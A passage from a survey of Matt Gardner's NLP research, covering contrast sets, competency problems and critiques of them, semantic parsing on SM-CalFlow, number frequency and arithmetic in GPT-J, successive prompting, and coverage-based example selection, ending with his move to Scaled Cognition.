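| IMDb | Is a film review positive? | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES | Which event came first? | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
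| UD English | Which word does a phrase belong to? | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Is an argument for or against a claim? | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Counting, sorting and arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Who or what does a word refer to? | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Applying a described cause to a new case | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions from web searches | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
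| MC-TACO | How long or how often do things happen? | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The parsing result (UD English) is the most informative. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase attaches to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it attaches to "demanded". If the parser's successes on originals and edits were unrelated, it would get both right about 30% of the time (0.647 × 0.460). It got both right only 17.3% of the time, which fits the paper's explanation that the parser had a fixed preference for one attachment and mostly ignored the rest of the phrase. On IMDb the same calculation gives 79%, close to the actual 77.8%, so the consistency score there adds little to the two separate scores.

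To check whether the edited items were simply harder, some of the authors answered items that others had edited. Their scores fell by between 0.4 and 6.8 points on four datasets, which did not include DROP, where a model's score had fallen the most. DROP's editors had added reasoning steps to some questions, which plausibly made them harder. But the model did best on those edits (67.5 F1) and worst where the editors had rearranged the order of events (47.3), so extra steps cannot account for most of the fall.

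Editing time varied widely. Three people took about 16 hours to produce DROP's 947 edited items, while fewer than 600 edited film reviews took about 70 hours. Parsing edits took 10 to 15 minutes each, and only a small fraction of sentences could be edited this way. The researchers still considered this little work compared with building a dataset.

A more basic limitation is that no formula defines a "small" edit. The editors decide which skills to probe and how, so a different team would produce different sets and scores. Gardner and colleagues accepted this and recommended that the dataset's own creators do the editing, since they know best what it should measure. They also advised against having a model in the loop, as DROP had, because the resulting sets would reflect that model's quirks. They noted that contrast sets can reveal a failure but cannot prove that a model has the skill, because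 nobody can write every possible edit. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) studies how reading comprehension models handle changes that occur naturally in text, an approach that depends less on editors' choices.

### Competency problems

Contrast sets left open which patterns in a dataset count as artifacts. Most researchers would call it an artifact if the word "cat" predicted that one sentence contradicts another, but not if "amazing" predicted a positive review. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argued that both are artifacts. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader judges the whole sentence. They defined a competency problem as one in which no single feature, such as a word, carries any information about the label:

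p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels)

for every label y and feature xᵢ. They granted that a program for sorting film reviews might as well exploit the word "amazing". Their objection was to counting such a program's success as evidence that it understands language.

Real datasets depart from this ideal because people write or choose the examples. Gardner and his coauthors modeled this bias by imagining a person who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source and rejects each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r, drawing again after each rejection. On average, 1 − r negative examples containing the word remain for each positive one, so the positive share of examples with the word is 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.2, that share is 55.6% instead of 50%. The researchers did not believe that people work this way, only that the outcome is similar.

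To detect such a bias, they used a standard statistical test:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where p̂ is the share of examples containing the word that have a given label, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is the number of examples containing the word. With p̂ at 55.6% and p₀ at 50%, z is about 1.1 for a word that appears 100 times and about 11 for one that appears 10,000 times. When they tested all 28,000 words in SNLI, the entailment dataset, the authors set a strict threshold that works out to a z of about 5. The same slight bias would therefore escape notice in a small dataset and stand out in a large one. Collecting more data in the same way does not dilute it.

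In SNLI, a very large number of words exceeded the threshold, including ordinary ones like "for", "to" and "there". The authors then gave a trained model single words as input. Words strongly associated with a label raised the model's probability for that label by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with weakly associated words. The authors acknowledged that one-word inputs are unnatural. The model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

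The theory also implied that, under strong assumptions, the edits used to make contrast sets remove artifacts only if they change the label about half the time. The BoolQ edits came fairly close to this rate, and almost all the word artifacts disappeared. The IMDb edits changed the label every time, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. The result matters most for anyone who wants to train on edited data. After correcting an error in their first proof, Gardner and his coauthors regarded the result as a guideline because human editing never meets the assumptions.

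In *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) used the test to filter training data. They had a language model write new entailment examples and discarded examples containing the features with the highest z values. Training BERT on the filtered data raised its score from 80.3% to 82.8% on a version of SNLI without the easy items, but lowered it from 90.5% to 88.1% on the ordinary test. Both changes are expected if some of the ordinary score came from artifacts.

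### Objections to the competency view

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argued that balancing single words is not enough. Suppose a training set has four examples, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data pass the competency test. But a model can memorize the word pairs and then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". If pairs are balanced too, the same problem occurs with longer phrases, and balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text leaves nothing for a model to learn.

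The second half of this argument is weaker against Gardner than the first, because he and his colleagues wanted to balance only simple features and expected the useful information to lie in combinations of features. But they conceded that their definition of "simple" was somewhat arbitrary, and the four-example dataset shows why that matters.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubted that full balance is desirable. People understand language partly through default assumptions, such as that someone who receives a gift is happy, and a model trained on perfectly balanced data would not learn these assumptions. This is a good reason not to balance training data fully, but it applies less to test data, which is meant to show whether a model can override a default when the context requires it.

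They described the field as an arms race in which researchers filter datasets more aggressively and larger models then solve them. One of their examples was DROP, on which F1 scores rose from 47 to 88 by 2020. They suggested replacing large training sets with a few examples or none, letting models decline to answer, and building larger test sets. Using few or no training examples has since become common practice with language models, although a model can also pick up artifacts from its pretraining text.

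Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objected to treating all correlations alike. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, and it is more likely to fail elsewhere, such as among reviewers who dislike pizza.

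An imbalance can also arise without biased annotators. If half of all reviews are positive and a tenth of each kind use negation, then 90% of reviews containing "delicious" will be positive, because people negate less often than they affirm. In Eisenstein's toy model, some word or phrase will predict the label unless exactly half the sentences contain a negation, and real language never comes close to that. Eisenstein concluded that a statistical test cannot identify the harmful correlations without knowledge of the task. On this view, Gardner's test is still useful for finding correlations that might be spurious.

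*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) complicates both positions. Some words, such as "not", affect the label but do not determine it alone. A model should ignore "pizza", but it should use words like "not" without relying only on them. Gardner does not seem to have published a reply to these objections, but he discussed the work with its authors before publication. Schwartz and Stanovsky thank him for this, as does Eisenstein.

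## Microsoft Semantic Machines, Scaled Cognition and later papers

Gardner left AI2 for Microsoft Semantic Machines between September 2021 and March 2022. *COVR* (Bogin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), which appeared in September 2021 and introduced a dataset of questions about sets of photographs, lists an AI2 address for him. The March 17, 2022 version of *Tailor* (Ross, Wu and colleagues, 2021) lists a Microsoft address, with a note that he did the work at AI2.

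Tailor automates the kind of editing that Gardner and his co-authors had done by hand for contrast sets. It labels each phrase in a sentence by its role, such as who acted, on whom, where or when. A user changes the labels, and a language model rewrites the sentence to match. For example, swapping two roles turns "the doctor comforted the athlete" into "the athlete comforted the doctor". When Ross and colleagues used Tailor to edit about 2% of an entailment model's training data, the model's score rose by 5.8 points on a test for reliance on superficial sentence structure. In a trial with random label changes, however, phrases ended up with the requested role only about 70% of the time.

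In *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2021), Asai, Gardner and Hajishirzi worked on models that retrieve 20 passages and may answer from the wrong one. They removed each passage in turn, and if the model failed only when one particular passage was missing, they counted that passage as evidence. They used such labels to help train a model to identify the evidence as well as answer the question. On a set of real search questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 48.3% to 49.8%.

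### Requests as programs

Microsoft bought Semantic Machines, a conversational software company, in 2018. Anthony Platanios, who joined in 2020 and had also studied under Mitchell, writes on his web page that the company's platform used a neural network to turn users' requests into programs in a proprietary language. Gardner had worked on this task, called semantic parsing, at AI2.

A public dataset from the company, SM-CalFlow, pairs requests about calendars and colleagues with programs. Gupta, Singh and Gardner (2022), in *Structurally Diverse Sampling for Sample-Efficient Training and Comprehensive Evaluation*, give the example "When is my next staff meeting scheduled for?", which becomes

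```
(Yield (Event.start (FindNumNextEvent
  (Event.subject? (? = "staff meeting")) 1L)))
```

The program runs from the inside out. The innermost part selects events with the subject "staff meeting", and `FindNumNextEvent` finds the next one (`1L` is the number 1). `Event.start` then gets that event's starting time, and `Yield` returns it as the answer.

A parser for SM-CalFlow is trained with the correct program for each request, unlike the semantic parsers that Gardner and others tried on DROP. The harder problem is that people can combine requests in far more ways than any dataset covers.

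Gupta, Singh and Gardner therefore looked for a better way to choose training examples. Their algorithm breaks each program into fragments of up to four connected parts. It picks the most common fragment not yet chosen, adds an example that contains it, and repeats. Training sets chosen for variety by this or similar methods beat random sets in nine of ten tests, often with about half as much data. The exception was the ordinary test on SM-CalFlow. Gupta and colleagues thought this was because over a third of SM-CalFlow's program patterns occur only once.

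Gardner's papers from this period are mostly collaborations with university researchers, particularly at Irvine. There seems to be no public record of his work on Microsoft's products.

### Arithmetic and the frequency of numbers

Gardner's earlier work on artifacts concerned datasets for particular tasks, but the general text that large language models learn from can contain artifacts too. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) looked for them in simple arithmetic. They used in-context learning, in which a model does a task from a few examples in its prompt, without further training.

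They tested three models from the research group EleutherAI because the group had published the models' training text, an 800-gigabyte collection called the Pile. The researchers counted how often each number appears in the Pile and asked the models questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" The first number was below 100 and the second was between 1 and 50. For each first number, they averaged the model's accuracy over many questions. They then computed the performance gap:

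Δ = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of numbers − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

A model that had learned to multiply should be about as accurate with rare numbers as with common ones. When its prompt contained two examples, GPT-J, the largest of the three models, was 77.6 percentage points more accurate with the most common tenth of the numbers than with the rarest tenth. Accuracy with the numbers 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 points.

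| Task for GPT-J | Accuracy, 2 examples | Gap | Accuracy, 16 examples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 35.9 | 77.6 | 40.9 | 73.3 |
| Addition | 88.2 | 16.8 | 88.6 | 16.4 |
| Multiplication written as "#" | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 39.6 |
| Addition written as "#" | 7.8 | 18.1 | 26.2 | 38.5 |
| Years to months | 21.8 | 58.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Decades to years | 76.5 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

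In the "#" tasks, the model had to work out the operation from the examples. For the last two tasks, the researchers counted how often the number appeared within five words of the time unit.

Razeghi and colleagues took the growing gaps in the "#" tasks as a further sign that the model was matching patterns from its training text. A simpler explanation for part of the growth is that a model with 3% accuracy has little room for a gap. The gap for decades disappeared for a similar reason, since that task only requires adding a zero and the model got every answer right.

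The paper made no causal claim and acknowledged that other factors might be involved. One likely factor is that common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easier than multiplying by 87 regardless of how often each appears in the training text. This would not explain much of the difference in accuracy between 23 and 24. To settle the question, researchers would need to train models on text in which they had changed the frequencies.

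OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was doing more than recalling sums, since phrases like "23 plus 18" were rare in its training text. The Irvine result weakens this argument because accuracy rose with the frequency of individual numbers. Razeghi and colleagues concluded that anyone claiming a model can reason should first check its performance against its training text. They considered a gap of zero between common and rare numbers probably necessary for such a claim, but not sufficient.

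The accuracy figures are now out of date because current models multiply two-digit numbers easily. The advice still applies to harder problems, but outsiders often cannot follow it because most leading developers do not publish their training text.

### Successive prompting

A language model can often answer a complicated question better if it first writes out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The model writes all the steps in one go, guided by one set of examples. *Successive Prompting for Decomposing Complex Questions* (Dua, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proposed asking for one step at a time instead. Gardner was the last of its four authors.

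They tested the method on DROP. To answer "Who kicked the longest field goal in the first half?", the model first generates a question about all the field goals in the first half and finds three, of 12, 42 and 33 yards. Its next question is which value is largest, and it answers 42. It then generates the question of who kicked the 42-yard field goal, answers Matt Bryant, and outputs that there are no more questions.

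Each small question and each answer comes from a separate query to the model, and the program picks new examples for every query. For instance, it can show the model how to list field goals using an example from a complicated question on another subject. The program can also send arithmetic to a calculator.

Dua and colleagues split 300 DROP questions into steps by hand and used Wikipedia tables to generate about 141,000 more questions with steps. With examples from both sources, GPT-J scored 24.9 F1 when it answered directly, 27.6 with chain-of-thought prompting and 29.9 with successive prompting. Adding the calculator raised the successive prompting score to 31.9.

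These scores are low, mostly because GPT-J was bad at the small questions, especially those with a list as the answer. Without the table questions, F1 rose from 30.8 to 40.3 when a model trained for the purpose replaced only the part that answered the small questions, and to 31.4 when one replaced only the part that split up the questions. With both parts trained and the table questions added, the system reached 50.2 on the test set, against 45.1 for the best earlier system with similar data. The 300 hand-split questions contributed little, as the trained system scored 51.3 on the development set with them and 49.8 without them.

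The choice of examples caused some odd mistakes. When asked how many of the personnel were not civil servants, the model should have subtracted 1,176 from a total of 2,234. Instead, it tried to find the difference between 100 and 1,176, and answered 1,111. DROP has many questions about what percentage of people do not belong to some group, which do require subtracting from 100. The program chose examples by their similarity to the question alone, not the passage, so the word "not" could lead it to choose examples about percentages.

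Dua and colleagues predicted that newer models might answer such questions without splitting them, which would make their generated data obsolete. Recent scores on DROP show that this has largely happened. But reasoning models still write out intermediate steps, and agents use other programs for calculations, so the general approach has lasted better than this version of it.

### Choosing examples as a set

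*Coverage-based Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Gardner and Singh, 2023) is about how to choose the examples that go in a prompt. The usual method ranks all available examples by similarity to the new request and uses the top few. These may be nearly identical, in which case they all leave out the same thing.

Suppose a user asks a calendar program to "Add a meeting with Jim and his manager for tomorrow". The two most similar examples are "Add a meeting with Jim tomorrow" and "Add an appointment with Jim for tomorrow". Neither shows how to find someone's manager, so the model writes a program that treats the manager as a name. A less similar example, about a meeting with Doug and his boss, contains the missing step, `FindManager`. With that example in the prompt, the model correctly writes

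```
CreateEvent(AND(with_attendee("Jim"),
  with_attendee(FindManager("Jim")),
  starts_at(Tomorrow())))
```

The method treats a request x as a collection of aspects s, and c(s, z) measures how well example z covers one of them. The coverage from a single example is

cover(x, z) = Σ c(s, z)

and from a set of examples Z it is

setcov(x, Z) = Σ max c(s, z)

Both sums run over the aspects of x, and the maximum is over the examples in Z. Each aspect therefore counts once, at the value from whichever example covers it best. With some invented values, the calendar request might look like this:

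| Example | Meeting | Jim | Manager | Tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment with Jim | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| Meeting with Jim | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Meeting with Doug and his boss | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 |

Ranking the examples separately selects the two about Jim, which together cover 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.2 + 1.0 = 3.2. The appointment with Jim and the meeting with Doug together cover 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.8, although the meeting with Doug has the lowest total of the three on its own.

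In the best version, the aspects are the words of the request. An embedding represents each word in its context, and c is its similarity to the closest word in the example, so "boss" can cover "manager". Checking every possible set would take too long, so the program starts with the best single example and keeps adding whichever one raises the coverage most. When none raises it, the program starts a new set and continues until it has enough examples. For this kind of formula, this search is guaranteed to reach at least a fixed fraction of the best possible coverage.

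The largest gains came on a version of SM-CalFlow. The table below shows the percentage of programs that OpenAI's Codex model got exactly right when given eight examples. The last column is for requests that combine familiar parts in new ways.

| How the examples were chosen | Ordinary requests | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 31.9 | 7.4 |
| Similarity of whole-request embeddings | 54.7 | 11.9 |
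| Shared words (BM25) | 65.4 | 29.4 |
| Word coverage, ranked separately | 72.5 | 31.5 |
| Word coverage, chosen as a set | 75.7 | 61.2 |

Choosing examples as a set helped much less elsewhere. On DROP it scored 66.4, against 68.1 for ranking examples separately by word coverage. With a smaller model, it scored 61.5 on judging the sentiment of film reviews, against 86.9 for random examples and 90.9 for separate ranking. A set chosen to cover every word can include examples that have little to do with the request as a whole. The method also misses anything the request leaves unstated, such as a reasoning step needed to answer it.

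Gupta and colleagues tested Codex and other models from 2023 or earlier. Prompts can now hold far more than eight examples, so a missing example is less likely to be a problem. However, the method's average advantage over ordinary similarity on semantic parsing was 7 points with the smallest model and 17 with Codex. This gives no reason to expect the advantage to vanish as models improve, though newer models may behave differently.

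### Scaled Cognition and Gardner's present role

Gardner used a Microsoft address on the successive prompting paper in December 2022 and listed Scaled Cognition as his employer on the 2023 paper. Platanios moved from Microsoft to Scaled Cognition in April 2023, as a member of the new company's initial team.

In its job advertisement *Research Scientist*, Scaled Cognition names its founders as Dan Klein, a professor at UC Berkeley, and Dan Roth, a former Microsoft vice president for conversational AI. This Roth is not the academic Dan Roth with whom Gardner wrote several papers. Accounts differ on whether the company was founded in 2022 or 2023.

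Scaled Cognition sells software agents for customer service that run on its own model, APT-1 (Agentic Pretrained Transformer), now usually called APT. According to SiliconANGLE's *Scaled Cognition nabs $100M to automate high stakes customer interactions* (2026), the model retrieves existing records instead of generating new data, and checks that it has completed a task before confirming it to the customer. The company told SiliconANGLE that retrieving records can reduce the risk of hallucinations (false statements a model makes up), but claims in its job advertisement that APT "eliminates" them. The company raised $100 million in June 2026, in a round led by Khosla Ventures that reportedly valued it at $750 million.

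Gardner's last confirmed post was at Scaled Cognition in 2023, and his newest papers on DBLP are from the same year. His old homepage, which lists him as a senior research scientist at AI2, is out of date. The entry *Matt Gardner* in an online directory of language model researchers links him to the AI company Cohere through a report on its Command A model. But the entry also places him at AI2 and lists only the old homepage as a source, so the Cohere connection may belong to someone else with the same name.

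Gardner does not appear to have made any public statements about AI safety, risk or governance.
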